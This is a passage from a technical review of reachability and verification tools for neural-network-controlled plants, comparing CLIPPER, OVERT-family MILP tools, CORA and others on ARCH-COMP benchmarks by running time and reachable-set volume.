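Further cuts can recover the original one-variable enclosure but not improve on it. With two variables, even a single grid cell contains two triangles, and one plane cannot follow the fold between them. When a cut falls between grid lines, CLIPPER extends the piece on each side outwards to a grid line. A cut at 1.5 in the example would produce enclosures on $[0,2]$ and $[1,4]$, whose overlap is sound but wastes some computation.

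### RAIL: one graph for the plant and the controller

RAIL inserts the BART bounds as nodes into the graph that bound propagation works on. At each time step, the state feeds a copy of the controller and one node for each enclosed plant term. An affine layer adds their outputs and any disturbance to produce the next state. Since the steps form a chain, a backward pass can run from the state at step 20 to the initial state.

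This is the symbolic scheme with linear bounds in place of 0–1 variables. It has the same circular dependency, and a preliminary run of one-step boxes again resolves it by setting the domains for the enclosures and neurons. Affine layers add no error, so for a linear plant with a linear controller, a single pass over any number of steps gives the exact range of each state variable.

The existing bound-propagation library relaxes a fixed list of basic operations. With BART, a term such as $v\cos\theta$ can enter the graph as one node. On the unicycle, this was faster than splitting the term into basic operations, but the bounds were looser.

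### Choosing what to split

A case in CLIPPER's search consists of a box of initial states and disturbances, limits on states at later steps, and limits on the inputs of some neurons, together with the relaxed enclosures that follow from them. The search repeats these steps until no case is left:

1. Take a case and bound the quantity under test with a backward pass.
2. If the bound proves the property, discard the case.
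3. If a sampled trajectory violates the property, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, score every possible split, carry out the best one, and add both halves to the list.

A split can halve a neuron's input range, the initial box, or the range of a state variable at an intermediate step. Splitting an intermediate state has no counterpart when a network is verified in isolation. It refines the enclosures at that step and narrows the controller's input.

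CLIPPER compares state splits with neuron splits using the gradient of the final bound, which it computes for both. On the competition benchmarks, this rule never chose a neuron. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the small controllers, whose relaxation adds less error than the plant's. In the unicycle's controller, only 7 of the 500 neurons were undecided in the first pass. The benchmark results are therefore informative about splitting states, but they don't show whether splitting neurons as well would help.

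A test with a much larger network did not settle that question. The system is an emergency brake with a linear plant and a controller that reads camera images, and a second network models the camera. An earlier study had left 3,868 of 10,000 cells of the state space undecided. CLIPPER resolved 1,116 of them in 120 GPU-hours, but 1,105 of those can be resolved by a hand-derived argument about stopping distance that does not depend on the network's behaviour. Analysing the network therefore added only 11 cells. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining cells to need neuron splits, which the scoring rule did not choose in this test either.

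### What splitting later states gains

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER with and without intermediate splits, stopping at 96 cases each time, and the intermediate splits made the final reachable sets smaller. On the unicycle, the volume was 1.4 times smaller than with initial splits alone, and the run took 25 percent longer. On the six-variable rigid-body attitude control benchmark, the volume was 1.7 times smaller and the run took 15 percent longer. The equivalent reduction in side length is 8 to 9 percent on both benchmarks, which may or may not change a verdict.

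The runs had equal numbers of cases but took different amounts of time. If time grows in proportion to the number of cases, the unicycle run that split only the initial set could have handled about 120 cases in the time the longer run took. That would make each side of an initial cell about 6 percent shorter, which is probably too little to match the other run.

Intermediate splitting takes extra time, probably because each intermediate cell needs its own run of one-step boxes for the remaining steps. But it narrows the later sets directly, whereas an initial split affects them only through all the steps in between.

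### Relaxing every operation separately

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends α,β-CROWN to GenBaB, which handles curved terms without a piecewise-linear enclosure. GenBaB breaks a formula into basic operations and bounds each one with a pair of lines or planes. For a product, the lower plane is a weighted average of the two lower McCormick planes, and GenBaB tunes the weight as it tunes the slopes of other bounds. For a sine, it uses the chord where that is a valid bound and otherwise a tangent with an adjustable point of contact.

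GenBaB then splits the input range of any curved operation. Before the search, it computes good split points for many possible ranges by minimising the area between the bounding lines on both sides of the split, and stores them in a table. This took one to two minutes for networks with a single type of curved activation. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates the bound after a split by substituting saved bounds that are linear in the input.

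The choice of neuron mattered far more than the split point. For a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, Shi and colleagues counted how many of 100 hard problems each version solved:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No splitting | 4 |
| Older scoring rule, split at the midpoint | 9 |
| New scoring rule, split at the midpoint | 56 |
| New scoring rule, precomputed split points | 60 |

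CLIPPER's scoring rule is derived from the older rule in this table, and CLIPPER also splits at midpoints, adjusted to the grid. The table's results are for image classifiers, so they may not carry over, but they suggest that a better rule could help CLIPPER more than a finer enclosure would.

Both methods let one split tighten several terms. In the unicycle, for example, splitting the heading improves the bounds on both $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. To save time, GenBaB leaves the ranges of all other neurons unchanged after a split, whereas CLIPPER recomputes the boxes for the later steps. Recomputing matters more in a closed loop, where a narrower state range at step 5 narrows every later enclosure.

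### What an exact search still does better

Bound propagation has a clear advantage for large controllers and also accepts smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh, which the MILP encodings of the OVERT line cannot represent. However, it does not treat the enclosure exactly. Given enough time, a MILP solver finds the true extreme values of the simplified system, up to its numerical tolerances, because it can select every segment, simplex and neuron state. Wang and colleagues show that bound propagation can also reach a definite answer for any ReLU network on its own once it has split all the undecided neurons. CLIPPER has no such guarantee for closed loops, because its cuts follow grid lines and a cell with two or more variables still gets a single plane.

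A MILP also accepts any linear constraint on the states, so the verifier can start from a set whose sides are not parallel to the axes, or add a relation between two terms such as $\sin\theta - \cos\theta \le \sqrt2$. Bound propagation takes a box as its input. To verify a Lyapunov certificate on a set $\{V \le \rho\}$, the tutorial on α,β-CROWN therefore checks that at every state in the surrounding box, either $V$ exceeds $\rho$ or the certificate's requirements hold.

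CLIPPER also reports each reachable set as a box, so the wrapping effect returns whenever it starts a new pass from one. Akinwande and colleagues call this its main limitation and think it explains the weaker results on plants whose reachable sets rotate as the vehicle turns. Bound propagation could use tilted boxes instead. A tilted box is an ordinary box followed by a linear map, which is an affine layer that the backward pass handles exactly. The verifier could bound sums such as $\theta + 0.14\,\omega$ instead of $\theta$ and $\omega$, then start the next pass with the layer that converts these sums back to $\theta$ and $\omega$. It would still have to find good directions for the tilted box, and the enclosures would still need ordinary boxes as domains.

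## How do the methods compare on benchmark systems?

Most comparisons use a shared set of small plants from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition in verifying continuous and hybrid systems. Its neural network controller category supplies the plant equations, trained networks, initial sets and properties. In the 2025 edition, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the next edition.

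The competition specifies its plants in continuous time. OVERTVerify, OvertPoly and CLIPPER need discrete steps, so their developers convert the plants with Euler's method, and their run times cannot be compared directly with the official ones. No developer of these three tools co-wrote either report, which suggests that the tools have not competed.

The table lists the discretised versions in *Closing the Loop*, the September 2026 paper by Akinwande and colleagues that compares the most tools.

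| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Activation | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 of 25 neurons | ReLU | 20 of 0.05 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 | ReLU | 50 of 0.1 s |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 3 of 100 | ReLU | 20 of 1 s, as printed |
| TORA 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 of 20 | Sigmoid; ReLU with tanh output | 10 of 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | ReLU | 50 of 0.2 s |
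| Navigation 1 and 2 | 4 | 2 of 64 | ReLU with tanh output | 30 of 0.2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | Tanh | 40 of 1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | Sigmoid | 30 of 0.1 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | ReLU | 20 of 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | Sigmoid | 50 of 0.1 s |

Two papers can use the same plant name for different problems. The OVERT pendulum runs for 25 steps of 0.1 seconds and must stay above −0.2167 radians. The pendulum in this table runs for 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, and its angle must lie between 0 and 1 from step 10 onwards. Because the problems differ, OVERT's 99 seconds on the first and OVERTVerify's 0.7 seconds on the second can't be compared to measure progress.

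### OVERT against NNV and dReal

Sidrane and colleagues, who published OVERT in 2021, found few tools that could handle a discrete-time nonlinear plant with a neural network controller. They compared OVERT with NNV on reachable sets and with dReal on feasibility queries, limiting each run to 12 hours.

| Problem | OVERT, reachable sets | NNV, reachable sets | OVERT, feasibility | dReal, feasibility |
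|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 50 neurons, 25 steps | 99 s, proved | 483 s, not proved | 77 s, proved | No result in 12 hours |
| TORA, 75 neurons, 15 steps | 232 s, proved | No result in 12 hours | 79 s, proved | 12,655 s (3.5 hours), proved |

NNV finished on the pendulum, but its reachable sets were too loose to prove the property. On TORA, it timed out. It was tracking nearly two million polytopes by step 8, because an undecided ReLU can split a set into two cases, and Sidrane and colleagues think this growth caused the timeout.

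dReal's proof on TORA probably owes a lot to the property. The two queries contain similar numbers of ReLUs, 1,250 for the pendulum and 1,125 for TORA, but the TORA property holds whatever the controller does. Even so, dReal needed about 160 times as long as OVERT.

The margins are large, but the competing tools were run outside their normal use. The OVERT paper uses its own adaptations of both tools for these queries, and its conclusion calls them "naive adaptations of existing tools". It tests only the smallest controller for each plant. It also runs both reachability tools without splitting the initial set, although splitting would have tightened both tools' results.

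### Polynomial zonotopes in CORA

Since then the main competitor has been CORA, a reachability toolbox that uses polynomial zonotopes instead of piecewise-linear enclosures. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points $c + \sum_i \xi_i g_i$, where $c$ is a centre, the $g_i$ are fixed vectors and each $\xi_i$ varies between −1 and 1. It is always convex with flat sides. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the $\xi_i$, so it can be curved. For example, the points $(\xi, \xi^2)$ form a piece of a parabola, which a MILP could only approximate.

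The one-state loop from the previous section shows what this gains. There $x$ lies between 0 and 4, the next state is $x' = x^2 - 6\max(x-2, 0)$, and states above 5 are unsafe. Write $x = 2 + 2\xi$. The square becomes $4 + 8\xi + 4\xi^2$ exactly, with no gap. The neuron's output is $\xi + |\xi|$, and on this range $|\xi|$ stays within $\tfrac18$ of $\xi^2 + \tfrac18$. Substituting both gives

$$x' = 3.25 + 2\xi - 2\xi^2 + e, \qquad |e| \le 0.75 ,$$

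so $x'$ lies between −1.5 and 4.5. This proves safety without splitting any case, whereas bound propagation without a split gave an upper limit of 8. The improvement comes from adding the curvature of the plant to the curvature of the controller before taking any bounds. Here the two largely cancel.

CORA takes a similar approach, combining polynomial approximations of the plant with a nonconvex enclosure of the network's outputs. Squaring a polynomial doubles its degree, and each undecided neuron adds an error term like $e$, so after a few steps the tool has to merge terms, which loosens the set. Akinwande and colleagues find that CORA does best on plants with few state variables, especially those whose dynamics rotate the set, because a zonotope, unlike a box, can rotate with it. CORA failed on the 12-state airplane and on six-state attitude control, which they attribute to a representation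 that requires more computation as the number of states and the size of the network increase.

### Taylor-model tools

A Taylor model describes each state variable as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Flow\* propagates these models through a plant. CROWN-Reach, one of the 2025 competitors, uses Flow\* for the plant and linear bound propagation for the controller.

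This split loses precision in the same example. The plant's square is again exact, but the neuron now contributes the line $\xi + \tfrac12$ and an interval of $\pm\tfrac12$. The result is $x' = 1 + 2\xi + 4\xi^2 \pm 3$, which ranges from −2.25 to 10. The interval replaces the ReLU's curvature, so nothing cancels the curvature of the square. Other tools, such as POLAR, also include the network in the Taylor model and can avoid some of this loss.

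Taylor models suit smooth plants, small sets and short horizons, where the interval remainder stays small. In the 2026 comparison, CROWN-Reach was the fastest and tightest tool on attitude control. That plant's equations for angular velocity contain only products, which a polynomial represents exactly, and the controller uses smooth sigmoids. On larger problems the interval remainder grows from step to step and suffers the wrapping effect. CROWN-Reach failed on the cruise control, TORA 1, the unicycle, the airplane and both navigation problems. It had to run in discrete time, which it was not designed for, so its failures are weaker evidence than its successes.

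### OvertPoly against OVERTVerify and CORA

In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande and colleagues tested OvertPoly on four competition plants with ReLU controllers, running every tool on the same processor. The table gives the running time and the volume of the final reachable set.

| Plant | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (50 neurons) | 1.1 s, 0.0527 | 0.7 s, 0.0524 | 0.7 s, 1.84 |
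| Cruise control (100) | 12.3 s, 0.0134 | 110.9 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 684,000 |
| TORA (300) | 562 s, 0.666 | 984 s, 0.643 | Not proved, 603 |
| Unicycle (500) | 3,941 s, 0.0000156 | 16,348 s, 0.0000098 | Crashed |

OVERTVerify always gave the smallest set, and OvertPoly was faster on everything except the pendulum. OvertPoly's loss in precision was modest. On the unicycle, its set was 59 percent larger by volume, or about 12 percent longer in each of the four dimensions. On the first three plants, both tools computed only one-step boxes, so those results do not include the long symbolic queries that make the MILP approach precise. The unicycle needed five symbolic queries of ten steps each.

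CORA's huge volumes are weak evidence of how tight its sets can be, because Akinwande and colleagues ran it at the lowest precision that still proved the property, which favoured speed. The cruise-control property also depends on only some of the six state variables, so the others could spread without affecting the verdict. On TORA, where the property covers all four variables, CORA's set was about five times as long on each side as OVERTVerify's.

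For the retrained unicycle controllers, speed alone is a misleading measure. The retrained 500-neuron network cut OvertPoly's time from 3,941 seconds to 1,165, but the reachable set grew to a volume of 36.2, over two million times larger than with the competition's controller. If 36.2 is the volume at the last step, as in the main comparison, the set cannot fit inside the goal region, which has a volume of 0.035. Akinwande and colleagues describe the new networks as better conditioned, which may be true for the solver, but a faster run does not help prove that the controller reaches the goal if the reachable set is too loose.

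### Twelve instances and six tools

The 2026 comparison has the widest range of tools and plants. It covers the three tools above, CLIPPER, CROWN-Reach and immrax, which propagates boxes using interval bounds on the plant and the controller. Sampled trajectories of the discretised plants violated four of the 12 specifications. For those four, the table gives the time to compute the reachable sets.

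| Instance | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111 | 10.0 | × | 60.4 |
| TORA 1 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 6.1 | × | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | × | × | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | × |
| Navigation 1 | 865 | – | – | × | × | 265 |
| Navigation 2 | 106 | – | – | × | × | 7.4 |
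| Pendulum (false) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| TORA 2 (false) | 0.3 | – | – | 12.7 | 0.8 | 17.3 |
| TORA 3 (false) | 0.1 | – | – | 8.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Airplane (false) | 14.6 | – | – | 61.1 | × | × |

Times are in seconds, × means the tool failed or was too imprecise, and a dash means the tool does not support the instance. No tool solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking benchmarks.

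CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 instances, CORA 8, immrax 7, and the two MILP tools and CROWN-Reach 4 each. If only proofs count, CLIPPER's lead over CORA narrows to six of the eight true specifications against five. The caption in *Closing the Loop* describes the 12 instances as the ones that CLIPPER supports, so the count would miss any benchmark that other tools could handle but CLIPPER could not.

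On the unicycle, CORA was about six times faster than CLIPPER, which was about 50 times faster than OvertPoly and 200 times faster than OVERTVerify. CORA was also fastest on both navigation problems, where the robot turns as it drives. CLIPPER was fastest on six instances, including all those with a pendulum, a cart or a car on a straight road.

Seven of the eight instances that the MILP tools do not support have controllers with sigmoid or tanh functions, which the tools' encodings cannot represent. The eighth, the airplane, has a ReLU controller, but with 12 states and six control inputs the MILP becomes too large for either tool. The limit on activation functions comes more from these implementations than from enclosures. Sidrane and colleagues enclosed each tanh neuron in the same way as a plant's nonlinear terms and obtained tight sets for a pendulum controller with 25 neurons. They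 did not expect tanh networks to scale as well as ReLU networks, since every tanh neuron needs its own enclosure.

The precision results are more surprising, since precision had been the main argument for the MILP approach. CORA had the smallest final set on six instances, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. Neither MILP tool had the smallest set on any of the four instances it supports. On three of those four, the MILP tools were run with one-step boxes in the earlier paper, so a slower symbolic run might still give smaller sets than the other tools.

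Several details of the setup affect the times. All six tools ran on one workstation, but CLIPPER also used the graphics card, while the MILP solver used only the processor. Akinwande and colleagues switched off the random simulations that CORA and CROWN-Reach can use to find violations quickly, so both tools took longer on false specifications than they would in normal use. The researchers also checked every tool's settings against its competition scripts, found that they had been running CORA with one set of defaults, and reran it with the proper settings. This made CORA's sets smaller but changed no verdict.

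### Results that changed between the two papers

In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, CORA could not prove the TORA property and crashed on the unicycle. In *Closing the Loop*, it solved them in 2.0 and 13.3 seconds, but its time on the cruise control rose from 4.8 to 60.4 seconds. The later paper uses a 2026 release of CORA with the developers' own settings and lets it split the initial set. Since the settings alone changed no verdict, the newer version or the splitting probably explains the TORA and unicycle results. The slower cruise control result is consistent with no longer using the lowest workable precision. The later results better reflect what CORA can do, and the earlier claim that OvertPoly outperforms it no longer holds for TORA and the unicycle.

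The MILP tools' times, by contrast, agree to within a second across the two papers, even for a run of four and a half hours. MILP run times are rarely that repeatable, especially with a newer solver version, so the later table probably reuses the earlier measurements.

This matters because the two papers print different time steps for TORA 1, 0.1 seconds in the first and 1 second in the second. The longer step cannot be right. With it, the first two state variables follow

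$$x_1' = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_2 - x_1 + 0.1\sin x_3 ,$$

and after three steps $x_1$ equals $2x_2 - 2x_1$ at the start, plus at most 0.3. From the given initial set this is at most −2.1. Every trajectory would leave the safe range of −2 to 2 at step 3, whatever the controller did, yet five tools report a proof. The step was almost certainly 0.1 seconds, in which case the proofs cover 2 seconds of motion and not the 20 that the printed values imply.

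### When discretisation decides the verdict

Euler's method also explains why two of the specifications, TORA 2 and 3, are false. Both require the cart to reach a small goal region within ten steps of 0.5 seconds. The cart's position and velocity mostly rotate around the origin. In continuous time this rotation preserves their distance $r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ from the origin, but each Euler step multiplies $r$ by $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$, while the sine term can change it by at most 0.05.

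The cart starts with $r$ of at least 0.86, and $r$ is at most 0.922 everywhere in the goal. After one Euler step $r$ is at least 0.94, and it keeps growing. No controller could reach the goal in this model, so the failure can't be used to judge the two networks in the benchmark. The timings are still a fair measure of how fast the tools compute sets, but the continuous-time tools are the ones to use for the competition's verdicts.

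### Two plants that no tool solved

The spacecraft docking problem has a linear plant, so every tool could represent its motion exactly, and the plant enclosure did not cause the failures. A more likely cause is the property being verified, which limits the craft's speed to $0.2 + 0.00205\,d$, where $d$ is the distance to the target. At the worst corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a small amount of looseness in the first steps is enough to make the proof fail. The initial set is also wide (each position coordinate ranges from 70 to 106), and the controller has 512 tanh neurons.

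The quadrotor, with 12 states, a sigmoid controller and 50 steps, is the only plant in the suite that has both a long horizon and that many states, though it is still a modest system by engineering standards. No controller in the table has more than 512 hidden neurons, and all of them read the state directly. Akinwande and colleagues point out that such small controllers favour tools like CORA, so rankings on these benchmarks may not carry over to the large networks that process camera images. Their paper's only test of such a network, the emergency brake, did not include CORA or either MILP tool.
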